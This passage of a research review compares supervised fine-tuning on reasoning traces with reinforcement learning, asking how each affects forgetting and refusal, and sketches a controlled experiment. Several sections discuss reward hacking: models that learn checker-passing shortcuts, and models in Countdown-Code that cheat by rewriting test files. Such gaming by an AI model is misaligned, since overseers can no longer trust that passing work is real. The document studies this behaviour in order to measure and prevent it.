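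However, the two papers disagree about distance, which didn't always predict forgetting in Chen and colleagues' experiments. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that sampling from a model and keeping only the correct answers gives the always-correct distribution closest to that model. Fine-tuning on such answers should therefore cause little forgetting, yet Chen and colleagues found severe forgetting in models that learned from their own earlier answers. This may be because the model memorised its particular sample of answers instead of learning the distribution they came from. A high learning rate could have had that effect, and Chen and colleagues did find that a lower one reduced forgetting. But the model then failed to reach the same accuracy on the new task, even with more passes through the data.

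These results are harder to apply to refusal. Shenfeld and colleagues tested no harmful requests. Chen and colleagues included two safety benchmarks but averaged their results with those for mathematics, general knowledge and other abilities, so the losses in the table don't show how much refusal changed. A chat model's refusals could plausibly fade like any other learned behaviour. Gaming a task is different, because a model that starts to write special cases for tests has usually learned something new. Training on on-policy text may preserve what a model already does well, but it can't stop the model from learning bad behaviour that is rewarded.

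### The same base model and the same mathematics

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, made one of the most useful direct comparisons of the two methods on reasoning. They started from Qwen3-14B-Base and about 47,000 mathematics problems, and trained three models:

- One learned from correct responses that Qwen3-32B had written with its thinking switched on.
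- Another learned from Qwen3-32B's correct responses with thinking switched off.
- The third learned by GRPO, with a reward for correct answers and no KL penalty.

They call the models UniReason. These are some of the scores, in percent:

| Benchmark | Base | SFT with thinking | SFT without thinking | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 16.0 | 55.7 |
| MATH-500 | 60.4 | 85.0 | 77.2 | 87.8 |
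| GPQA Diamond | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
| HaluEval (spotting made-up content) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

The RL model improved slightly more at mathematics than the model trained on thinking traces and kept its other abilities, while both supervised models lost much of theirs. This comparison is much fairer than one in which reinforcement learning barely changed the model.

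Long traces don't explain all of the damage. Scores on HaluEval and IFEval fell just as far in the model trained without the teacher's thinking, so something else about the supervised training must have caused those drops. On MC-TACO, the model trained without the thinking lost less than 2 points and the one trained with it lost almost 30, so the effect of traces evidently depends on the task.

The HaluEval scores probably don't measure how often the models make things up. In HaluEval, a model must reply "Yes" or "No" to whether an answer, a piece of dialogue or a summary contains false information. If the two replies are correct equally often, random guessing scores about 50%. A model could score 2.3% by getting nearly every judgement backwards, but it's far more likely that the scorer found no usable answer. Even the base model scored below chance. The scores may therefore show mainly that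 the supervised models had stopped giving short answers in the required form.

Huan and colleagues also compared how far the models had moved from their actual parent, the base model, whereas Kini and colleagues measured from a chat model. On IFEval prompts, the KL divergence from the base was 0.283 for the model trained without thinking and 0.019 for the RL model. On mathematics, it was 0.372 and 0.084. In one example, a user asks for a resignation email. The supervised model's response had 158 tokens that the base would have ranked differently, many of them words such as "wait" and "alternatively", while the RL model's had 14. The counts exaggerate the difference because longer responses have more tokens that can shift, but the supervised model still carried a habit from mathematics into a task where it's no use.

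Their summary measure, the Transferability Index, is less reliable than the raw scores. It divides the average relative change on a group of benchmarks by the average relative change in mathematics. On non-reasoning tasks, the model trained without thinking scores −250 and the model trained with thinking scores −41, although the second lost more (65% on average, against 45%). The first scores worse only because it gained so little in mathematics. The RL model's +29 is also unreliable, because nearly nine-tenths of it comes from CoQA, where the base model had scored just 10%.

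The study also clarifies that the UniReason model, which Yong and Bach used as an example of reinforcement learning alone, started from the pretrained base and so was never trained on reasoning traces. But reinforcement learning may not account for all of its willingness to help with harmful requests, since Ren and colleagues found that the same base already complied fully with a fifth of the requests in a different set. Huan and colleagues didn't test harmful requests.

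### How much training each model received

Huan and colleagues matched the two methods by training steps. The supervised models made 1.5 passes through the data in batches of 512, or about 138 steps, and the RL model trained for 140. But the supervised learning rate was 50 times higher, and the RL model had far more text to learn from. It made 16 attempts at each problem, so if each of its batches held 512 problems, it wrote more than a million attempts, while the supervised models saw about 70,000 examples.

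Ren and colleagues suspected that the supervised models in such studies had stopped too early. They trained the same base model on about 20,000 traces from the same teacher, for eight passes instead of one or two, and tested it along the way. These are averages over three runs, in percent:

| Updates | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval | TruthfulQA (helpful answers) | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
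| 0 (base) | 14.7 | 37.5 | 64.2 | 94.4 | 54.7 |
| 20 | 24.3 | 15.5 | 35.6 | 49.8 | 50.2 |
| 40 | 39.1 | 38.6 | 45.4 | 77.9 | 74.6 |
| 80 (one pass) | 48.3 | 42.0 | 58.2 | 81.4 | 72.0 |
| 160 | 55.3 | 48.2 | 61.7 | 88.6 | 73.1 |
| 320 | 61.3 | 53.3 | 65.9 | 94.5 | 71.8 |
| 640 (eight passes) | 66.0 | 54.5 | 68.4 | 96.0 | 72.8 |

The model first got much worse at programming, following instructions and giving helpful answers, then recovered and ended up better than the base on all three. Trace training would therefore appear to ruin a model if it stopped after 20 updates, but to improve nearly everything if it continued to 640.

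Much of the early drop probably came from responses that never ended. The model seems to have learned to produce long reasoning before it learned to finish it. After 20 updates, the average response to an IFEval prompt was about 28,000 tokens long, close to the limit of 32,768. By the end of training, the average was 3,800 tokens, about the same as the base model's.

HaluEval is the exception. The untrained base scored 54.7%, and the model reached 74.6% after 40 updates and later scored 72.8%, so its gain isn't a recovery from damage. Short training therefore can't explain why Huan and colleagues' supervised models scored 2% to 3%. A difference in the tests is a more likely explanation, since the two groups' scores for the same untrained base differ by 19 points.

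Short training doesn't fully explain the IFEval losses either. Ren and colleagues' model scored 58.2% after 80 updates, while Huan and colleagues' scored only 42.3% after about 138. Ren and colleagues deleted the thinking before checking whether a response followed its instructions, and Huan and colleagues don't mention doing so. This difference could matter when the instruction is a word limit, for example, but it can't explain why the model trained without thinking scored 41.4%.

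The number of updates is also a poor measure of how much a model has learned. Ren and colleagues trained two models for 640 updates each with the same batch size, one on 2,500 examples repeated eight times and the other on about 20,000 examples used once. The first did better on AIME (61.7% against 48.0%) and gave more helpful answers on TruthfulQA (96.2% against 86.3%). But training for 16 passes, with twice the learning rate and no decay, made the model worse even at mathematics. The smallest Qwen3 model they tested, with 1.7 billion parameters, barely recovered.

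The kind of off-policy text also matters. Ren and colleagues trained the base model on human-written solutions to the same mathematics problems, which were short and sometimes skipped steps, and its IFEval score fell from 64.2% to 52.8%. Training the base model on Qwen3-32B's solutions instead, with the thinking removed, raised the score to 71.7%. Both sets of solutions were off-policy, but Qwen3-32B belongs to the same model family as the student, so its text was probably closer to what the student would have written. That would fit Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation, although the human solutions may have lowered the score simply because they were worse.

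With enough supervised training, reinforcement learning's advantage in general abilities mostly disappears. Ren and colleagues' GRPO models scored 65.9% and 69.7% on IFEval and 67.5% and 70.9% on HaluEval, about the same as the trace-trained model, although they had learned far less mathematics, so this isn't a fair comparison either. But after all eight passes, the trace-trained model still complied with far more harmful requests than its parent, even though it followed ordinary instructions better. Undertraining is therefore a poor explanation for lost refusals, though it may explain many reports of other lost abilities.

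The best way to correct for unequal training is to compare models that have learned the new task equally well. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings and compared each method's best results at the same level of skill. Supervised fine-tuning still caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning, and in mathematics its small gains came with a sharp loss of other abilities. But Shenfeld and colleagues didn't train for as long as Ren and colleagues did on long traces, so those abilities might have recovered with more training.

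### When rewards leave safety unchanged

Cho and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why reinforcement learning might not affect refusal. They assume the model first picks a path $r$, a general way of responding, and then writes the text. Each path has a fixed probability of success $g(r)$ and a fixed probability of being safe $s(r)$. The parent picks path $r$ with probability $p(r)$.

Reinforcement learning looks for new probabilities $q(r)$ that earn more reward without moving too far from the parent. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, it maximises

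$$F(q) = \sum_r q(r)\,g(r) - \beta \sum_r q(r) \log \frac{q(r)}{p(r)}$$

To find the best $q$, multiply each of the parent's probabilities by $e^{g(r)/\beta}$ and divide by the total so that they add up to 1:

$$q^*(r) = \frac{p(r)\,e^{g(r)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_r p(r)\,e^{g(r)/\beta}$$

Substituting this into the objective gives

$$F(q) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, q^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $q$. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when $q = q^*$, so $q^*$ is the best solution. Reinforcement learning therefore reweights each path by $\exp(\text{success}/\beta)$.

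To find the effect on safety, write $w(r) = e^{g(r)/\beta}$ and average $s$ over the new probabilities. The change is

$$\mathbb{E}_{q^*}[s] - \mathbb{E}_p[s] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_p(s, w)}{\mathbb{E}_p[w]}$$

Average safety changes only if safer paths tend to get larger or smaller weights than other paths. If safety and success are independent, their covariance is zero and average safety stays the same.

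Suppose $\beta = 0.5$ and there are two equally likely paths, one that always succeeds and one that always fails. The weights are $e^2 \approx 7.389$ and $e^0 = 1$, so the new probabilities are $7.389/8.389 \approx 0.881$ and $0.119$. If both paths are safe 90% of the time, average safety stays at 0.90. But if the successful path is safe 80% of the time and the failing path is always safe, average safety falls from 0.90 to $0.881 \times 0.8 + 0.119 \times 1.0 \approx 0.824$.

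The same formula works for any other property of a path, including gaming the checker. Suppose a model takes a shortcut 10% of the time, and the shortcut always passes the checker while honest attempts pass 20% of the time. Training raises the share of shortcuts to 35% with $\beta = 0.5$ and to 99.7% with $\beta = 0.1$. This fits what Helff and colleagues found with their train puzzles, where shortcuts spread when the checker accepted them but not when it rejected them. The theorem therefore implies that reinforcement learning strengthens whatever tends to go with reward, whether or not that is good behaviour.

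### Where the theorem stops helping

Cho and colleagues also bound the change in safety when safety and success are related. The change can't be larger than $\sqrt{\chi^2(q^* \,\|\, p)}$, where $\chi^2$ is another measure of how far the new probabilities are from the old ones. In the example where safety falls from 0.90 to 0.824, the bound is 0.76, ten times the actual change.

At realistic values of $\beta$, the bound is usually too loose to be useful. Cho and colleagues used 0.0001 for their 7B models and 0.001 for the 32B one. At 0.001, a path that succeeds 90% of the time gains a factor of about 22,000 over one that succeeds 89% of the time. If every path either always succeeds or always fails, the best solution practically eliminates the failures, and the bound approaches $\sqrt{1/a - 1}$, where $a$ is the parent's success rate. This is 1 for a parent that solves half the problems and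 3 for one that solves a tenth. Safety is a probability and can't change by more than 1, so the bound doesn't constrain the change on any problem that the parent fails at least half the time, which is where reinforcement learning has the most to teach.

Real training also stops long before reaching the best solution. Huan and colleagues used no KL penalty, so the formula would require dividing by zero. How far their model moved depended on the learning rate, the number of steps and the model's own attempts. Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation is more useful here because it doesn't need a penalty.

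A more basic problem is that the theorem applies to one prompt at a time. On a mathematics problem, almost every path is harmless, so average safety stays the same, as expected. Responses to a harmful request earn no reward during mathematics training, so all paths get the same weight and the theorem predicts no change. This prediction assumes that a model can change its answers to mathematics problems without changing its answers to anything else. Real models use the same parameters for every prompt, and the debate is about how mathematics training affects responses it never rewarded.

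The theorem can't explain why the two methods would differ. Under the same assumption, trace training would also leave refusals untouched, because the traces contain no harmful requests, yet it clearly weakens refusal in many models. An explanation has to cover how changes spread from one kind of prompt to another. The research on forgetting is a better guide to this, although its evidence is mostly about abilities.

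Cho and colleagues' experiments can't fill this gap on their own, since several of their RL runs taught the models very little. After RL, one 7B chat model's score fell from 91.4% to 90.4% on grade-school math problems and from 77.2% to 76.2% on MATH-500, so the small change in its harmfulness is weak evidence that training on rewards preserves safety. Comparing how the UniReason RL model and its base respond to the same harmful requests would be a much stronger test, because RL raised that model's AIME score from 13.0% to 55.7%.

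## An experiment that would separate the explanations

Most published comparisons change several things at once, such as the parent, the teacher, the amount of training and the source of the text. A cleaner test would train copies of one parent on the same questions and change one thing at a time. Seven models would be enough to separate the main explanations. The unsafe rates here are hypothetical:

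| | Model | Training | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Parent | None | 10% |
| 2 | Traces | Imitates a reasoning teacher's long traces and answers | 40% |
| 3 | Answers only | Imitates the same answers with the thinking removed | 18% |
| 4 | RL | RLVR on the same questions | 15% |
| 5 | RL's outputs | Imitates correct responses from the finished RL model | 14% |
| 6 | Traces without RL | Imitates long traces from a teacher that never had reinforcement learning for reasoning | 36% |
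| 7 | Traces, then RL | RLVR starting from the "traces" model | see below |

The parent should be a chat model that already refuses most harmful requests, since a base model rarely refuses and so leaves little room for a decline. It should not have been trained on reasoning traces or with reinforcement learning for reasoning. The teacher for the "traces" model should come from a base model unrelated to the parent's, so that hidden patterns in the teacher's text are unlikely to affect the student.

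### What each contrast tests

| Contrast | Points | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only − parent | 8 | Ordinary fine-tuning on another model's text |
| Traces − answers only | 22 | The trace text |
| Traces − traces without RL | 4 | What the teacher's reinforcement learning passes on |
| RL − parent | 5 | The total effect of rewarding the model's own attempts |
| RL's outputs − parent | 4 | The part of that effect that the RL model's text can reproduce |

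With these numbers, trace training adds 30 points, of which 8 come from ordinary fine-tuning and 22 from the trace text. This would strongly support the view that the traces cause the change. The 30 points include the 4 from the teacher's reinforcement learning. Some of those 4 may also be part of the 8, because the "answers only" model learns from the same RL-trained teacher.

If reinforcement learning adds 5 points and imitating the RL model's outputs adds 4, only 1 point is left to attribute to the learning rule. The reward could still be responsible for the other 4, because it shaped the outputs the student imitated. Hidden patterns in those outputs could also account for some of the effect, since the RL model and its student start from identical weights.

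If rewards were the main cause, the RL model would show most of the increase. If the teacher's rewards were the main cause, the "traces without RL" model would stay close to "answers only". If long thinking were the cause, every model that thinks at length would become less safe, however it learned to do so, and would become safer again when made to answer directly. Researchers should therefore test each model twice, with its thinking and with an empty thinking section. This would also show how much of the 22 points comes from what the traces taught the model and how much comes from thinking about the request.

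### Training the parent on the RL model's outputs

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that a comparison of supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning is ill-defined unless it specifies where the demonstrations came from. The RL model's own outputs are the most informative source, because training on them changes the learning rule while keeping the text roughly the same.

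Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on mathematics problems. They then fine-tuned one fresh copy of Qwen2.5-7B on about 14,500 correct responses from the finished RL model, one per problem, and another on correct responses from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model.

Both fine-tuned models were about as good at mathematics as the RL model. On twelve other reasoning benchmarks, reinforcement learning raised the parent's average from 33.8 to 43.8. The model trained on the RL model's outputs scored below the RL model, and the one trained on Qwen3-14B's outputs scored lower still.

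Most of the remaining gap seems to come from the amount of data. GRPO had used eight attempts per problem, but the fine-tuned models were trained on only one. Supervised fine-tuning nearly matched GRPO when it used as many correct responses as GRPO had produced (about 39,000), and matched it when the incorrect responses were added (about 138,000 in total). If an experiment used only one response per question, a difference caused by data quantity could therefore look like an effect of the learning rule.

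The benchmark scores may partly reflect formatting, though. The model trained on Qwen3-14B's outputs scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options. Guessing would give about 10%, so the scorer probably couldn't extract an answer from most of the model's responses.

Chen and colleagues ran a similar test, fine-tuning a model on responses generated throughout GRPO training. The fine-tuned model gained slightly less on the new task than the RL model and forgot slightly more. In Shenfeld and colleagues' test, the student matched its RL-trained teacher, but both were small image classifiers, not language models. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) also saves responses from every step of a teacher's reinforcement learning, but uses them to train a separate student. The finished model's outputs are the better choice for the experiment here, because early responses come from a model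 that has barely changed.

These results suggest that the text explains most of reinforcement learning's effect on a model's abilities. It is still unclear whether the same is true of refusals, because Hou and colleagues' benchmarks test reasoning, Chen and colleagues average their safety results with other scores, and an image classifier doesn't refuse requests.

### Long traces from a teacher without reinforcement learning

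The "traces without RL" model is the hardest to make. Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on traces from several sources and tested it on 256 competition problems:

| Source of the traces | Examples | Average tokens | Accuracy, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model | 50 | 3,444 | 19.3% |
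| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, told to reason at length | 2,499 | 1,162 | 12.3% |
| The same, with 20 long traces in the prompt as examples | 4,953 | 1,214 | 11.5% |
| The latter, edited to add self-checks or a failed attempt | 4,953 | 1,345 to 1,406 | 11.1% to 12.4% |
| People with experience of mathematics competitions | 50 | 2,679 to 3,171 | 3.9% to 5.5% |

Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, a larger model that doesn't reason at length, scored 11.7%. Only QwQ's traces produced a clearly higher score, and 20 of them were enough. The chat model's traces were much shorter, which might explain why they failed. But the human traces were nearly as long as QwQ's and produced the lowest score, so length doesn't fully explain the results.

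If a student of a non-reasoning teacher keeps its refusals, the reason might be that the teacher had no reinforcement learning, or that the student never learned to reason at length. Comparing the two students is informative only if they write traces of similar length and solve similar numbers of problems. The same difficulty arose in *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025), where synthesised traces lengthened the student's responses much less than distilled ones did.

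Changing the teacher's reward might be more practical than removing it. The models from Helff and colleagues' two runs on train puzzles would be suitable teachers, because both runs started from the same reasoning checkpoint and only one had a checker that accepted shortcuts. If a student of the shortcut-taking teacher gamed its tasks more than a student of the other teacher, even after a filter had removed every shortcut from the traces, the effect of the teacher's reward must have been transmitted through the remaining text.

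### Why the design needs reinforcement learning after the traces

The first six models can't show whether trace training changes what reinforcement learning does. If the two effects simply add up, a model with both should have an unsafe rate of 10 + 30 + 5 = 45%. Suppose the "traces, then RL" model has a rate of 55% instead. The interaction is then

$$I = 55 - 40 - 15 + 10 = +10 \text{ points}$$

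Reinforcement learning would add 15 points after trace training but only 5 without it. If the rate were 30%, $I$ would be −15, and reinforcement learning would repair some of the damage.

Researchers should decide before they see the results whether they expect effects to add in percentage points or to multiply the odds. Reinforcement learning raises the parent's odds of an unsafe answer from 10:90 to 15:85, a factor of about 1.59. The same factor would raise the "traces" model's rate of unsafe answers from 40% to about 51%. That result would show no interaction on the odds scale, but it would be an interaction of 6 points on the percentage-point scale, where the expected rate is 45%.

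The interaction between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can be large. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle in one file and the code that tests the solution in another. A model could solve the puzzle or cheat by rewriting either file. Of eight models trained with reinforcement learning alone, six did not learn to cheat. The researchers then fine-tuned those models on about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, 1.2% of which cheated. The fine-tuned models still almost never cheated, but several began cheating within 100 steps of further reinforcement learning.

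Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up cheating on 96.3% of problems, although neither method alone had made it cheat. $I$ is therefore about +96 points, and both methods would have seemed harmless if tested separately. This is an extreme case, because the training data contained actual cheating on the same task. Llama-3.1-8B didn't learn to cheat even after fine-tuning, so repeating the experiment with a second parent would also be wise.

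The starting model also mattered in a more ordinary setting, customer support. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) compares two agents trained with GRPO and the same reward. One started from an off-the-shelf model and the other from a distilled checkpoint. Both made things up less often than the distilled model without reinforcement learning. But the one that started from the distilled checkpoint gave text answers less often, perhaps because it retained some of its teacher's behavior.

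### Random rewards as a placebo

An eighth model could serve as a placebo by going through the same reinforcement learning as the RL model, but with a coin flip deciding each reward. If its refusals fell by as much as the RL model's, the cause would have to be something about the procedure other than which outputs are rewarded, such as repeated training on the model's own text.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, reports that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. With random rewards, Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse.

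There are several competing explanations:

- GRPO's cap on updates, known as clipping, might reinforce whatever the model already tends to do. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) provides evidence against this. Clipping was active at most 0.2% of the time in its runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and accuracy often improved without it.
- The model may have seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.
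- Stronger models may benefit more because fewer of the responses that random rewards reinforce are wrong.
- The untrained model's score may be too low. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that the official chat format made the Qwen base models much less accurate, so part of the gain could come from getting used to the format.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the effect of training with random rewards depends heavily on the parent model and on luck. Two OLMo 2 checkpoints were trained on identical responses with identical random rewards, 16 times each. When the responses came from the earlier checkpoint, the later one rose from 13.5% to 80.0% accuracy on synthetic arithmetic problems in its best run, but gained only 4.5 points on average. The earlier checkpoint never finished above 9.5% when trained on the same responses. A single random-reward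 run would therefore be a poor placebo. The experiments measured accuracy, so they also don't show how random rewards affect refusals.

### How to match the amount of training

There is no neutral way to give all the models equal training.

Matching the models by number of training steps is easiest, but a step of reinforcement learning and a step of imitation can involve very different amounts of text and change the model by very different amounts. The comparison can also fall during a temporary drop in performance, such as the early dip that Ren and colleagues found in trace training.

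Matching by capability means comparing checkpoints that solve the same number of problems. This works for "traces" and "RL" if both learn enough, but not for "traces" and "answers only". In Ren and colleagues' experiment, the model trained without thinking reached 17.0% on AIME 2024, while the one trained with thinking reached 66.0%. To match the two at 17%, researchers would have to compare the finished answers-only model with a very early checkpoint of the trace-trained model, from the stage when it wrote very long responses and kept exploring unproductive paths.

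Matching by KL divergence compares models that have moved equally far from the parent. This could hide the effect under study, because traces may weaken refusals by moving the model further. KL divergence is also an imperfect measure of damage. Across Chen and colleagues' experiments, its correlation with forgetting was 0.52. When they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on general knowledge, using the model's own earlier answers produced a smaller KL divergence than using another model's answers (3.0 against 9.2) but slightly more forgetting (14.0 points against 11.9).

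It is better to save checkpoints throughout every run and plot the unsafe rate against steps, accuracy and KL divergence. If the "traces" model is less safe than the "RL" model on all three plots, the choice of which quantity to match can't explain the difference. If the order changes between plots, the amount of training is probably part of the explanation.

### Prompt format and thinking budget

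Every model should get the same system prompt, chat format and sampling settings in training and testing. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) includes a control that changed both the dataset and the tags around the reasoning, and acknowledges that this control doesn't isolate the other differences between the two datasets. The "answers only" data should keep the same tags with nothing between them, so that removing the reasoning doesn't also change the tags.

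The thinking budget should also be the same for every model, and large enough for nearly all responses to finish. Researchers should report unfinished responses separately from refusals.

### How many prompts and how many runs

To detect a difference between unsafe rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, each model needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

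prompts. For 20% and 30%, this gives $7.84 \times 0.37 / 0.01 \approx 290$. Common sets of harmful requests, such as HEx-PHI with 300 and StrongREJECT with 313, are just large enough. But several of the differences in the hypothetical example are much smaller:

| Contrast | Rates | Prompts per model |
|---|---|---|
| Traces and answers only | 40% and 18% | about 63 |
| Answers only and parent | 18% and 10% | about 290 |
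| RL and parent | 15% and 10% | about 680 |
| Traces and traces without RL | 40% and 36% | about 2,300 |
| RL and RL's outputs | 15% and 14% | about 19,400 |

The formula treats the two sets of responses as unpaired. Giving both models the same prompts and comparing their answers to each one usually requires fewer prompts. For example, if 5% of prompts get an unsafe answer only from the first model and 15% only from the second, about 150 prompts would be enough to distinguish 20% from 30%. The interaction needs more because it combines the sampling errors of four models. Detecting the 10-point interaction above would take about 550 unpaired prompts per model. The experiment probably couldn't detect the last contrast in the table, so it could show that the RL model's outputs reproduce most of its effect, but not that the share is exactly four-fifths.

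Testing on more prompts can't correct for a lucky or unlucky training run. Suppose that unsafe rates vary across runs of the same recipe with a standard deviation of 3 points. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of $3\sqrt{2} \approx 4.2$ points, so a 4-point effect could easily be chance. With five runs per model, this standard deviation falls to 1.9 points. Ren and colleagues found that their results with traces were fairly stable across seeds, but Mao, Yu and colleagues' results show that reinforcement learning can be far less predictable, at least with random rewards.

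The error bars should also reflect this variation. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), a study of reward hacking, averages four or five reinforcement learning runs per condition, but it calculates its confidence intervals by resampling responses pooled across those runs. The intervals may therefore be too narrow to account for how much results vary between runs.

### More than one disposition

Refusals alone could give a misleading answer, because traces might weaken refusals while rewards teach gaming. The same models should therefore face at least three kinds of test:

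- Harmful requests, along with harmless ones that sound dangerous, so that a model can't look safe by refusing everything.
- Tasks that a model can game, with a separate check of whether it really solved them. Countdown-Code is convenient because a program can verify the true solution exactly.
- Factual questions where "I don't know" counts differently from a wrong answer.

Testing more dispositions also raises the chance of a false positive. Five contrasts on three dispositions make 15 tests. If none of the effects were real and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be $1 - 0.95^{15}$, or about 54%. Researchers should name in advance the few contrasts that matter most and correct the rest for multiple comparisons.

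### What open models already provide

OLMo 3 comes closest to a ready-made version of the experiment. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* tests 7B checkpoints that include a parent, a trace-trained model, models trained with reinforcement learning alone, and a model trained with both traces and reinforcement learning. But these stages used different questions, the trace-trained model learned from more than traces, and DPO came between the traces and the final reinforcement learning. The checkpoints also don't include an "answers only", "RL's outputs" or "traces without RL" model.

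Other studies include some of the missing conditions. Ren and colleagues include "answers only", and Hou and colleagues include "RL's outputs". The training recipe in *OpenThoughts* would make it easy to train the "traces" model again with other teachers, but R1, QwQ-32B and Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus are all reasoning models, so they can't be the teacher for "traces without RL".

The easiest approach may be to extend the UniReason models that Huan and colleagues made from Qwen3-14B-Base, which already include the parent, a trace-trained model and a well-trained RL model. Fine-tuning the base on the same traces with the thinking removed would give "answers only". The RL model is public, so anyone could sample its correct responses and fine-tune the base on them. Running the same reinforcement learning on the trace-trained model would leave only "traces without RL" missing. A chat model would still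 be a better parent for the tests of refusal.
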